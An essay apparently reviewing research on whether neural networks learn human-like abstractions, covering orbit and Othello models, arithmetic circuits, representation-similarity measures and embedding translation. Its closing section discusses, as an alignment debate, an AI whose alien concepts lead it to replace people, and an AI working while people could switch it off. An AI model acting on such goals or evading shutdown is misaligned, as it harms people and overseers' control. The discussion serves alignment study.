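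The force test also shows only what the network learns next, which may differ from what it already contains. Vafa and colleagues chose this test because a variable that a classifier can find may play no part in the network's behaviour. That is a good reason to use it when judging whether people can rely on the network in new tasks, but finding out whether the network contains a concept that could be translated requires examining its internal structure.

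*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals are no more related than any other two, so the network has to learn which intervals are close together. It had learned this only partly. The best linear readout of the coordinates from the token embeddings had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. A network that represents positions this poorly can hardly compute distances or a force that depends on them.

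Liu and colleagues trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, and added noise to the inputs so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then looked for two sets of variables, the forces in Newton's law and the dimensions of the ellipse that Kepler used to describe an orbit. The result depended on how many past positions the network could use:

| Past positions available | R² for forces | R² for the ellipse |
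|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

These learners differ, but both have compact abstractions that physicists recognise, and each abstraction can be translated into the other. In these simulations the sun's pull is the same in every system, so a planet's position determines the force, and two successive positions determine the whole ellipse. Whether a network learns Kepler's or Newton's abstraction therefore affects which quantities are easy to read from it more than which ones can be computed from its input.

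Networks given more past positions had lower errors, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Selecting networks for accuracy would therefore favour Kepler's ellipses over Newton's law. With broader data, such as three bodies of similar mass or a rocket that fires its engine, simple ellipses would fail and forces would become more useful. Liu and colleagues likewise speculate that a Newtonian network would predict better in unfamiliar situations, but their experiments don't test this. They also used simpler data than the original study and read the activations with linear probes, so it is uncertain whether their networks would pass the force test.

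Work on Othello suggests another reason why accurate networks might lack the expected concept. Vafa and colleagues took a network trained to predict moves and retrained it to output the whole board. It often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the true one. The network did summarize the position, but more coarsely than a human player does. Two different boards can allow the same next moves, and a network that only has to predict the next move gains little by distinguishing them. A transformer can also look back at the earlier moves at every turn, so it never has to represent a complete board.

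Language models also did poorly in a small test. Vafa and colleagues gave three models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet and ten force values, without saying that the values were forces, and asked for the missing values. Newton's law must have appeared many times in all three models' training text, so any failure lay in recognising that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems and used models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about larger models in general.

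### Two networks that draw the same skull

In the taxi and orbit studies, a network's odd internals could eventually show up as errors. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks with practically identical outputs on every input. Each network draws a single picture by taking a pixel's position and distance from the centre as input and giving the pixel's colour as output, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. A researcher can also draw each internal unit's activation as a picture.

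One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures generated by networks. Visitors chose the pictures they wanted to breed, and a program made random changes to the networks behind them. After many generations, this produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull's network in ordinary layers, then trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to copy the skull by gradient descent. The two networks produce pictures that look the same.

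The evolved network represents the skull's left-right symmetry in its early layers and has separate units for the outline, eyes and mouth. The trained network has twelve layers of irregular patches that combine into something symmetrical only at the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network can make the skull open its mouth or wink, while changing one in the trained network only distorts the picture.

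Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation "fractured" because it splits a single idea, such as symmetry, into unconnected pieces, and "entangled" because things that should be separate affect each other. The network therefore has no compact abstraction of the skull's symmetry.

The trained network might only look disordered because the researchers examined it unit by unit. Kumar and colleagues checked this by picturing other combinations of units and by shifting all the weights in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, and the evolved one still changed in sensible ways. These results weaken the objection, but a more complicated translation might still reveal order in the trained network. The comparison also relies on visual judgement, and the evolved skull is a rare success that visitors selected from a huge number of pictures.

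The task is about as narrow as possible because every pixel of the picture is in the training data. The network never has to generalise, so it gains nothing by storing the two halves of the skull as one. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training on many skulls might unify the representation, but leave this to future work. They also report earlier experiments that evolved networks towards a fixed target picture and produced more units and connections than the Picbreeder originals had. Gradient descent may therefore matter less than having a fixed target.

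For language models, their evidence comes from behaviour. In three attempts at each version of a sum, GPT-3 always added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers correctly, but always got the answer wrong when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that it had no single procedure for counting. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake. It may have learned one procedure or enough separate ones to cover all the usual cases, and as the skull shows, we can't tell which from correct outputs.

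In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), two of whom had worked on the skull study, tried to produce the tidier kind of representation with gradient descent. They trained an autoencoder to compress and reconstruct a second network's activations, and trained that network to do its task while keeping its activations easy to compress. When the second network learned to draw a Picbreeder butterfly, its internal pictures followed the butterfly's structure better than those of an ordinary network with nearly the same output. Gradient descent can therefore produce more orderly representations, but the improvement required a pressure towards regularity that ordinary training lacks. For pictures, the evidence of improvement again comes from visual inspection.

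### Unexpected methods of arithmetic

Arithmetic gives a more measurable test, because a network that has learned a general method should solve problems it has never seen. Sheppard and colleagues used arithmetic modulo 97, which works like a clock with 97 hours, just as 9 + 5 = 2 on an ordinary clock. Their baseline transformer learned to solve its training problems in division within 1,000 steps, but for tens of thousands of steps it solved almost none of the problems left out of training. At about step 79,000, it passed 99% on those problems. This delayed success is called *grokking*. During the delay, the network resembles a lookup table with missing entries, so this training procedure produces a general method only if the engineer lets it run long enough.

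With the autoencoder added, the typical run needed about one-twelfth as many steps. That figure counts only the transformer's steps, and the autoencoder needs training as well. Still, this result is the best evidence here that networks with more regular internals tend to generalise better.

When Nanda and colleagues examined a transformer that had grokked modular addition in 2023, they found that it had built up a regular method gradually, well before its scores on new problems rose. Nobody had taught it the method, which uses waves. The network represents a number a by the sine and cosine of an angle w · a, where w = 2πk/n for some whole number k. For n = 12 and k = 1, this is just the number's place on a clock face. It then combines the two numbers by a rule from school trigonometry:

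cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

A similar formula gives the sine, and together they determine the angle of the sum. The network does this for several values of k and outputs the answer that fits all of them.

Other networks use a variant that researchers call the "pizza", in contrast to this "clock". It takes the midpoint between the two numbers' places on the circle. On a twelve-hour clock, the midpoint for 9 + 5 lies towards 7. The midpoint for 11 + 3, which also makes 2, lies towards 1, directly opposite. Both midpoints are on the same line through the centre, and that line stands for the answer 2. The method fails for 10 + 4 because the two numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. A network can avoid this problem by using several circles with different values of k.

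These methods differ from one another and from the way most people would do it, by adding the numbers and subtracting 97 if the total is 97 or more. But they are compact and use mathematics that people already knew. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that they are all versions of one strategy, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact form can find a sum modulo 15 from its remainders on division by 3 and by 5. If these are 2 and 4, the answer must be in both {2, 5, 8, 11, 14} and {4, 9, 14}, so it is 14.

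A prime number such as 97 can't be split in this way. According to the paper, the networks' units respond instead to sets of numbers that are roughly evenly spaced, and the networks find the number that belongs to all the relevant sets. The paper reports that this description fits every architecture it examined, and compares the clock and pizza circuits to different machine code for the same program.

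Whether these networks converge depends on the level of description, because they use different circuits but the same general strategy. Almost any two systems agree under a loose enough description, so a convergence claim has to specify the level before anyone compares the networks. The strategy here is specific enough to exclude a plain lookup table, which has no units that respond to evenly spaced sets.

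Broader training doesn't necessarily lead a network to the method people learn at school. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis which found that the language model Claude added 36 and 59 partly by making a rough estimate from numbers near 40 and 50. They take this as evidence of fractured representations. But people also estimate sums, and a system that combines an estimate with a more exact calculation might be using two reasonable abstractions.

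### Comparisons with brains and chess players

All these tests compare a network with a known rule. Neuroscientists can also compare image classifiers with the brain, typically by checking how well a network's activations predict neurons' responses to the same pictures. Earlier work had found that networks optimised to recognise objects predicted responses in the higher visual areas of primates well. Linsley and colleagues reported in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) that such networks were becoming worse models of inferotemporal cortex, a region that helps primates recognise objects. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) makes the point more generally.

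This trend is hard to attribute to weak networks, because the mismatch grows as accuracy improves. Narrow training could still be responsible. Training a network to label photographs rewards any cue that predicts the label, including cues that no animal uses, and a more accurate network may rely on more of those cues. Fel, Linsley and colleagues have also worked on bringing networks' recognition strategies closer to people's. If that succeeds without reducing accuracy, the divergence comes from the training target rather than from accurate vision. The comparison also depends on the choice of pictures and neurons, and a network could predict neurons badly yet contain concepts that people would understand.

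Researchers can test more directly whether people can understand a network's concepts by trying to teach those concepts to them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) did this with AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without human supervision. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, they developed a method to extract concepts from the network's internals and illustrated the concepts with chess positions. Four of the world's top grandmasters studied the positions, and all four got better at solving positions of this kind. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have knowledge that people lack but can learn.

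Four players is a small sample, and they might have learned which moves tend to work in such positions without acquiring the concept that AlphaZero uses. The result also doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge the method failed to extract. It does show that an unfamiliar concept can be translated, even if doing so takes a new method and some of the best players in the world.

AlphaZero plays chess better than any human, so limited capability can't explain this difference from humans. Narrow data probably doesn't explain it either, because self-play gave AlphaZero far more experience of chess than a person could get in a lifetime. If stronger players generally find concepts that weaker ones miss, this kind of difference will last, and more training may increase it. That would still be compatible with Wentworth's view that weaker systems use only some of the natural abstractions available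 to them, provided that people can learn the rest.

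## Which solutions gradient training selects

The two skull networks produce the same image with very different internals, so a low loss doesn't determine what a network contains. If trained networks agree anyway, training must favour some low-loss solutions over others. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) prove that it does for one simple kind of network. Almost all of this network's best solutions differ internally, but an idealised version of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) selects only solutions that agree.

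### Equal loss, different representations

The proof is about *deep linear networks*, which multiply their input by one matrix after another:

f(x) = M_out · W_D ⋯ W_2 · W_1 · M_in · x

Training adjusts W_1 to W_D. M_in and M_out stay fixed and represent the rest of a larger network, so Ziyin and Chuang call the trained part "embedded". The target outputs are y = Vx + ε, where V is the relationship to learn and ε is noise that doesn't depend on x.

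Two of these networks can differ in depth, width and fixed matrices. They can also receive the same data in different forms, Z_A x and Z_B x, as long as Z_A and Z_B are invertible, so neither form loses information. This roughly models a picture and its caption. Two layers are *aligned* if, for any two inputs, the inner product of their activations is the same in both layers, up to one constant factor. Aligned layers can therefore differ only by a rotation or reflection and a change of overall scale.

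Inserting a matrix T and its inverse between two layers of a network with the lowest possible loss shows why most solutions aren't aligned. W_(i+1) becomes W_(i+1)·T, and W_i becomes T⁻¹·W_i. T and T⁻¹ cancel in the product, so the outputs and the loss stay the same. But the activations between the two layers change, and so do the relations between those activations, unless T is a rotation or a change of scale.

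Suppose a layer with two units represents a cat as (1, 0), a dog as (0, 1) and a fox as (1, 1). The fox is at 45° to both. Multiplying the first unit's activations by ten and dividing the weights applied to them by ten doesn't change the network's outputs, but it moves the fox to (10, 1), which is 6° from the cat and 84° from the dog. Every invertible T gives another solution with the same outputs.

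### What the noise in training adds

SGD takes steps of finite size and bases each one on a random part of the data. Earlier work had shown that, to a first approximation, it therefore minimises

average loss + η · average of ‖∇ℓ‖²

where η is the step size and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on a single example. This gradient isn't zero even for the best possible network, because the noise ε leaves an error on nearly every example, and each error pushes the weights in some direction. The second term favours networks in which these pushes are small. When η is tiny, the loss takes priority, and the second term only decides between solutions that share the lowest loss.

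With two trained layers and no fixed matrices, the penalty is, apart from a constant factor,

E[ ‖ε‖² · ‖h‖² ] + E[ ‖W_2ᵀε‖² · ‖Zx‖² ]

where h = W_1 Zx is the hidden layer's activations. The first part comes from the gradient for W_2 and the second from the gradient for W_1. Weaker activations reduce the first part, but then W_2 has to be larger to produce the same output, which increases the second. The best balance between the two is unique, up to a rotation.

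This balance doesn't depend on the form of the input. Suppose two networks must each reproduce two unrelated lengths that vary equally and have equally noisy labels. Network A receives both in metres, while network B receives the second in centimetres, which makes its number 100 times as large. B's first layer can compensate with smaller weights for that input. The penalty depends on the activations h but not on W_1, so keeping the second length large would not lower B's loss. The hidden layer therefore represents the two lengths with equal strength in both networks.

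For networks of any depth, Ziyin and Chuang insert a matrix that varies gradually, along with its inverse, and show that the penalty has a single lowest point. There, a layer's activations h and the gradients g that reach it during training vary in the same directions and in the same proportions:

E[h hᵀ] ∝ E[g gᵀ]

This and the requirement that the whole product be correct determine the activations up to rotation and scale. The resulting formula contains V and the variation in x and ε, but not the fixed matrices, the form of the input or the layer's position. Any two layers are therefore aligned, whether they belong to the same network or to different ones.

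This is a typical-learner claim with a failure rate of zero, for one idealised training procedure and many architectures. It describes the lowest points of the penalised loss, but Ziyin and Chuang do not prove that SGD reaches them. They report that experiments with deep linear networks have confirmed the result.

### What breaks the alignment

Ziyin and Chuang describe six things that destroy perfect alignment, several of which are common in practice. One is *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights that engineers often add to training. It acts on W_1 directly, so it pushes network B's weights for the centimetres to be small. If weight decay alone determines the solution, B represents the second length ten times as strongly as the first, while A still represents both equally.

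Changing the form of the labels also breaks alignment, even though changing the form of the input doesn't. If network B has to *predict* the second length in centimetres, its hidden layer represents that length 100 times as strongly as the first. Ziyin and Chuang note that nobody has tested this kind of theoretical prediction experimentally. The theorem gives little reason to expect vision and language models to align, because what they predict differs by far more than a unit of measurement.

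The other four exceptions are:

- Training by *gradient flow*, an idealisation with infinitely small steps, has no gradient penalty. The difference between W_(i+1)ᵀW_(i+1) and W_i W_iᵀ never changes during training, so networks with different random starts end up with different representations.
- A network can get stuck at a *saddle point*, where the gradient is zero although the loss could still fall. It has then learned only part of V.
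- The two data sets can each contain features that the other lacks. If the labels depend on those features, the networks have to represent different things.
- The aligned solution can lie in such a steep part of the loss surface that steps of realistic size overshoot it. Training then stays at what researchers call the *edge of stability*.

The proof also requires prediction errors that don't depend on the input. A language model doesn't meet this condition, because some passages are much harder to predict than others.

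Even without these exceptions, deep linear networks are a poor model of what real networks compute. The middle layers in the theorem only rotate the data, which is why they all align. In a real network, the layers gradually turn pixels or words into something more abstract. Real networks are also less aligned. On a common scale where the theorem's perfect alignment would score 1, Ziyin and Chuang put vision and language models at around 0.2.

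### Capacity, tasks and simplicity

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) had proposed three other mechanisms. One is capacity. Two small networks may be unable to form the best representation and learn different substitutes, while two large networks can both reach it. This argument works only if there is a single best representation, but a deep linear network has infinitely many equally good ones, and making it larger adds more.

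Training a network on more tasks also narrows the range of representations it can use, because each task rules out some of them. A network that only has to tell ripe fruit from unripe can ignore shape, but it can't if it also has to name the fruit and estimate its weight. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) proves that if the tasks together cover the variables that underlie the data, a classifier that performs all of them optimally has to represent those variables. Huh and colleagues had worried that limits on energy might make specialised systems diverge, but the 2024 paper argues that such limits could instead encourage simple features that generalise.

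Inserting T and its inverse leaves the outputs for every task unchanged, so no number of tasks can rule out these rearrangements. More tasks can make two networks contain the same information without making them arrange it in the same way. For an engineer who can search for a translation between the networks, the shared information may matter more than the arrangement.

The last mechanism is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of training to find simple solutions among those that fit the data. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) treats it as the most relevant of the three mechanisms to its account of convergence, which assumes that a unique and consistent process generates the data. But the evidence for simplicity bias is mostly about the functions that networks compute. Random weights produce simple functions far more often than complex ones, and studies of how closely SGD follows this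 pattern have had mixed results. All the best solutions of a deep linear network compute the same function, so a preference for simple functions doesn't favor any of them over the others, and it doesn't favor either of the two skull networks.

A bias toward simplicity could make representations converge only if it applied to a network's internals. Sheppard and colleagues got tidier internals from gradient descent, but only by adding an autoencoder that rewarded tidiness. This suggests that ordinary training has at most a weak bias toward simple internals.

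### Two ways to inflate a similarity score

To support their hypothesis, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that could solve more tasks had more similar representations. They then compared vision models with language models on pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to the vision model and the ten most similar captions according to the language model. The score, called *mutual nearest neighbours*, is the average share of the ten pictures whose captions are among the ten captions. Better language models had higher scores.

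The scores were low. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on the original 1,024 pairs and reported a score of 0.135 between a vision model and a language model. On average, the two models shared 1.35 of ten neighbours, compared with 0.1 for two unrelated sets of neighbours.

The trend also depended on the measure. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares the two models' similarity scores for all pairs of items and equals 1 if the scores are the same apart from a constant factor. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says that Huh and colleagues found only a "very weak trend" with CKA, even between models of the same kind. It also says researchers disagree about what representations are supposed to converge to.

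Some of the apparent convergence came from the width of the networks. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that greater width raises CKA, a similarity score, even between unrelated representations. If the activations are independent random numbers, a short calculation gives a CKA of about d/(n + d) for d dimensions and n items, which is 0.8 for 4,096 dimensions and 1,024 items. Real activations vary mostly in a few directions, so the effect is smaller, but a wider model can still score higher without its representations being more similar to another model's.

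Depth has a similar effect, because researchers usually report the best score among all pairs of layers. Two networks with 8 layers each have 64 pairs, and two with 32 layers each have 1,024. Even if all the scores are meaningless, the highest of 1,024 tends to be higher than the highest of 64.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the data so that captions no longer matched their pictures, then rerunning the whole procedure, including the choice of the best layers. They counted only the part of the real score above the level that about 95% of the shuffled scores fell below. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For mutual nearest neighbours, it stayed at about 0.85. They concluded that networks become more alike in which items are neighbours, but not in the overall arrangement or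 distances. However, the remaining correlation of 0.45 for CKA is still a trend, although a much weaker one.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that this comparison mixes up two differences. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. It connects all the items with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts how many links two models share. Better models were also more similar by this measure after correction. Requiring linked items to be at similar distances as well lowered the scores and flattened the trend, both locally and globally.

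This is good evidence that networks differ more in the distances between items than in which items are related. The evidence for global agreement is weaker, because the new measure is also partly local. A minimum spanning tree links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree.

### Larger samples and better captions

In a sample of 1,024 items, even the ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of the sample, a fairly coarse group. The nearest match to a photograph of a car might just be another car, because the sample contains nothing closer. With millions of items, the nearest match in a vision model can be a car in the same pose, while in a language model it is a caption about the same make of car.

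Koepke and colleagues tested this by adding more items. With 15 million, the score between vision and language models for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. A larger collection makes the test harder for any two models that aren't identical, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between vision and language models stayed stable when the researchers counted the closest 1% of items instead of the closest ten. They concluded that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently.

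Missing information could explain part of the difference, since a caption may not mention the car's pose. Koepke and colleagues therefore generated descriptions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into classes. Agreement between vision and language models stopped improving at 100–250 words. They also used *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which compares how two models rank the distances between all pairs of items. By RSA, agreement between vision and language models was only 51–58% of the agreement among vision models, compared with 83–92% by CKA.

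The results for single classes support the conclusion about detail less clearly than the large collections do. Within a class, such as one breed of dog, RSA between vision and language models was 77–85% of the level among vision models. For the average positions of whole classes, it was 0.79, or 84% of the 0.94 between the least similar vision models. Relative to agreement among vision models, agreement between vision and language models was therefore about as good on fine distinctions as on coarse ones.

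Koepke and colleagues also tested whether stronger language models still agree better with vision models, using 55 language models and the original 1,024 pairs. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line fitted to the older models predicted the recent models' scores worse than the recent models' average did. On two older tests of language prediction and common sense, the trend partly continued.

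The captions may explain this. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models on data sets with different captions. With Wikipedia's captions, which are short and often describe little of the picture, the correlation between a model's score on a knowledge test and its agreement with a vision model was 0.46. It was 0.66 with detailed descriptions by human writers, and 0.59 when a language model shortened those descriptions to a tenth of their length. A caption's clarity therefore seems to matter more than its length. Agreement also rose with scores on science questions, but not significantly with scores on school mathematics.

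This only partly answers Koepke and colleagues. The 21 models include old and weak ones, so the overall correlation could stay positive even if agreement among the strongest has stopped rising. Herbst and colleagues also used samples of 1,024 items, which don't test fine detail.

In their other comparisons, separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3 with good captions, compared with about 0.5 for models of the same kind. They scored higher than CLIP and SigLIP 2, models trained specifically to match images with text, so a higher score doesn't simply reflect more training to connect the two kinds of data. The agreement was concentrated in later layers and in about 100 dimensions, out of 1,536 to 5,120 in the language models. In Ziyin and Chuang's theorem, by contrast, every layer aligns with every other.

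### Translation without a dictionary

A more direct test of convergence is to translate one network's representation into another's. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for text embedding models in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They trained a translator on a million embeddings from each of two models. The two sets came from different texts, so there were no matched pairs to learn from, and the translation had to be based on the overall shape of the two sets.

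The translator maps both kinds of embedding into a shared space and then out again. During training, other networks learn to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, while the translator learns to produce embeddings that they can't distinguish. It also has to preserve the similarities between texts, and an embedding translated to the other model and back has to return to where it started. These requirements all seem necessary, since translation failed when Jha and colleagues left out any one of those they tested.

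For models built on different base networks, the translated embedding of a new text was closer to the correct target than to any other of 8,192 candidates in 82–100% of cases. Without translation, the embeddings of the same text in two such models were almost unrelated. Jha and colleagues could also reconstruct some of the content. For some pairs of models, the reconstructions revealed information about 80% of a set of company emails, as judged by a language model.

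This is the strongest evidence here for a practical form of convergence, because researchers found the translation and used it without access to the network that had produced the embeddings. But the success rate measures only part of what an embedding contains, since picking one text out of 8,192 takes 13 bits of information. The average cosine similarity between translated and correct embeddings was 0.74–0.87, where 1 is a perfect match. At a similarity of 0.8, 36% of the translated embedding's squared length comes from a component at right angles to the target.

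Translation also worked less well further from the training conditions. The translators were trained on users' questions and Wikipedia answers. On medical records, translations between models with different base networks matched the correct text in only 1–60% of cases. On ordinary text, translations into CLIP's text embeddings did so in 0–35% of cases. Jha and colleagues chose the best of several training runs because this kind of training is unstable.

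### What each measure can miss

Each of these measures can give a misleading picture of the concepts that two networks share:

| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which items are closest to each item | Distances, and fine detail if the sample is small |
| Spanning-tree overlap | Which items the shortest set of links connects | Distances, and relations between items without a direct link |
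| CKA | Similarities between all pairs of items | Concepts that account for little of the variation |
| RSA | The order of all pairwise distances | The size of the distances, and which concepts cause a mismatch |
| Translation accuracy | Whether a translated embedding is closest to the right text | Detail that isn't needed to tell the texts apart |

Suppose one network represents 100 independent concepts with equal strength, and another represents 99 of them identically but lacks the last. Their CKA is 0.995. If an engineer needs the missing concept, such as whether a statement is honest, she can't tell from this nearly perfect score that it is missing. In the example of the two networks with the lengths, weight decay makes B represent the second length ten times as strongly as the first. The CKA of those networks is only 0.71, even though both contain the same two concepts and a single division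 converts one representation into the other.

None of the measures shows whether a network uses what it represents or whether people share its concepts.

### Human-made data or a shared world

Today's networks could agree because they have learned from the same human choices and have similar designs. They learn mostly from photographs and text that people chose to produce. People tend to take pictures from eye level and center the things that interest them, and their captions already sort the world into categories such as trees, dogs and cars. Many of the networks are also transformers trained by similar methods. Koepke and colleagues say that one should expect broad agreement on categories from networks trained on overlapping internet data.

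Ziyin and Chuang cite a study in which networks trained on unrelated data did not align at all. This fits the explanation based on shared data. It also fits the natural abstraction hypothesis, since a network that learns only about traffic and one that learns only about proteins have no common subject to represent.

A defender of convergence can reply that narrow data lead to narrow agreement and that broader data should widen it. Photographs, satellite images, medical scans and protein structures all have different biases, so a network that learns from all of them has to find what they have in common and can't rely on photographers' habits. Huh and colleagues make a similar argument about tasks.

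People designed the satellites and scanners, chose their resolution and decided where to point them. Critics can argue that more data therefore extends the human point of view without leaving it. But instruments can record things their designers never expected. In the 1930s, an engineer looking for the source of static in radio telephone calls picked up radio waves from the Milky Way. So the human origin of an instrument doesn't show that the concepts learned from its data are merely human.

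Broader data might also fail to produce a single set of concepts. Physicists describe water as a smooth fluid at one scale and as molecules at another, and a network that learns about both scales may keep two separate descriptions. This would count against a unified representation, but two networks that each kept the same two descriptions would still have converged.

Researchers could separate these explanations with simulated worlds, where they control both what exists and what a camera records. For example, they could build two towns with different objects, weather and traffic. In each town, one camera would take pictures the way human photographers do, and another would take them from random places in random directions. The researchers would train many networks on each of the four collections, using several architectures and random starts, and then compare all the networks on the same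 new scenes, which neither camera style had selected.

If the world causes the agreement, networks from the same town should agree even when their cameras differed, and networks from different towns should agree less. If human choices cause it, agreement should follow camera style across both towns. If similar designs cause it, agreement should depend mainly on whether two networks share an architecture. All three causes could contribute, and the experiment would show how much each matters. Adding other sensors, such as radar and microphones, would test whether more varied data widens agreement.

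The simulation's weakness would be that its programmers would build the towns out of human concepts such as "car" and "tree". A further test could train networks only on recordings from unattended sensors at random positions in a real forest, without captions or labels. If those networks developed variables for individual trees, human photographs and captions could not be the reason.

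## Whether realistic training makes the counterexamples irrelevant

Nobody has run these experiments, and an engineer who has to release a system next year might say that she doesn't need them. Nobody will build a giant lookup table or a Solomonoff inductor either, so she sees no reason to count them against a claim about real machines. Her argument has three premises:

1. Capable systems will come from local search with limited resources, meaning a process such as gradient descent or evolution that improves a system in small steps.
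2. This kind of search almost never produces a learner without the shared abstractions.
3. The rare exceptions do little harm, or people notice them in time.

If all three hold, only the typical-learner reading matters in practice. Similarly, all the air in a room could in principle gather in one corner, but this is so unlikely that we can ignore it. Physicists can calculate that probability, but nobody has measured how often training fails to produce a given abstraction, so the claim that it almost never fails is still a guess.

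### Training methods change

Capable systems will probably come from local search, a process that keeps small improvements. Every capable predictor so far, whether a brain or a network, came mainly from such a process, and the alternatives, such as complete lookup tables, require too many resources.

But local search includes procedures that produce very different learners. Visitors to Picbreeder produced a network that draws a skull, and gradient descent trained another network to copy the image. Both processes worked in small steps, but only the visitors' network had separate units for the eyes and the mouth. In Ziyin and Chuang's linear networks, adding weight decay breaks perfect alignment. A failure rate measured under one method is therefore weak evidence about the rate under another.

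Wentworth expects training methods to change. In the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he wrote that AI was probably about one transformer-sized advance away from the systems that "take off", though he expected these to include some kind of neural network. If AI systems take over part of the design of training methods, those methods may change even faster.

A trained network can also rely on parts that no local search produced. For example, a language model that runs code can pass a question about an orbit to a simulator that a physicist wrote. Gradient descent trained the network, but the simulator's variables determine the answer. An engineer who looked only inside the network would miss them.

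### What follows if convergence fails

Wentworth thinks convergence is likely. In June 2024, he put about 10–20% probability on the view, which he attributed to Yudkowsky, that AI systems will use concepts alien to ours in the places that matter. He considers a "99% probability of doom" reasonable if that view is right.

He reasons that people express every instruction and goal in their own concepts. If "person" has no faithful counterpart in an AI's ontology, an AI that cares about "persons" cares about something other than people, and might replace people with things that fit its own concept and use fewer resources. Interpretability tools would find only rough correlations with human concepts, and these would fail in new situations. If most human concepts do have short, faithful translations, the usual approaches to alignment become possible again.

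Wentworth expects that in a world without natural abstractions, translations would exist but be very long, and he calls their complete absence an oversimplification. Length matters because a developer has to specify the right translation. Suppose she does this only by answering yes-or-no questions about whether something is a person. Each answer provides at most one bit. If the concept takes 50 bits to specify in the AI's ontology, 50 well-chosen answers might be enough. If it takes at least 10 billion bits, she needs at least 10 billion answers, which would take more than 300 years at one per second.

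### Electrons, actions and effort

Yudkowsky's reply under the post was less extreme than the view Wentworth had attributed to him. He expects an AI's concepts to somewhat resemble human ones when they serve only to predict the natural world, and he wouldn't be surprised if the AI had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects less resemblance in concepts about possible actions, and much less in *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them.

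Yudkowsky's example is the concept "easy to understand". People sort problems this way because thinking takes effort for them. An AI without anything like effort might sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them. He allows that a translation may exist even here, because the human concept is fairly general. But he considers human values and corrigibility (roughly, a system's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective.

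If he is right, convergence claims could hold for the concepts that researchers usually test, such as dogs, cars and orbits, but not for the ones that matter for alignment. A high similarity score between two networks would then not show that they share the concepts alignment depends on.

One commenter asked whether the same argument makes any two people a danger to each other, since their brains differ too. Another answered that human brains share most of their architecture, so the differences are smaller. The first commenter then asked how much difference is too much, but nobody gave a figure.

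The best reply to Yudkowsky is that human behaviour depends on human internals, just as human values do, so a system that predicts people has a reason to model those internals. The commenter who made this argument described watching a younger cousin grow up and finding it useful to have an idea of what the cousin would later come to value. Similarly, a teacher who knows the correct answer to a problem can better predict students' mistakes.

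This reply is convincing for learners that can't simulate whole brains. It also shows that a concept can be reflective for people without being reflective for the AI. A system that never tires can still learn which explanations tire people. It can also understand a value without sharing it, as a tobacco company can understand its customers' wish to stay healthy. The same commenter saw little reason to expect the AI's own goals to resemble the values it models.

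The reply also depends on a person's values being definite enough for different predictors to find the same ones. Another commenter doubted this. One could say that a thermostat "wants" its sensor, the room, or the whole world to be at 20 degrees, and its normal behavior fits all three descriptions. Similarly, a woman who drives to work may want above all to survive but judge risk badly, or she may judge risk well and value convenience. Two AIs could predict her behavior equally well and disagree about what she wants.

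The objection to this was that there is a fact about what the woman would accept in situations that haven't arisen, but no such fact about a thermostat. That seems right for many questions. For example, almost anyone would refuse to have their family replaced by robots. It is less clear that there is such a fact when a choice would change the person making it, such as moving to another city and finding new friends.

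Another reply was that an AI whose concepts had no translation into ours couldn't use human science, because it couldn't understand the books. It would have to repeat centuries of experiments, which take time however fast it thinks, and people could switch it off in the meantime. An AI that does understand the books would, on this view, probably come to understand human values too. The argument works for the case of a completely alien mind but barely weakens Yudkowsky's position, because understanding textbooks on electrons mostly requires the predictive concepts that he expects AIs to share.

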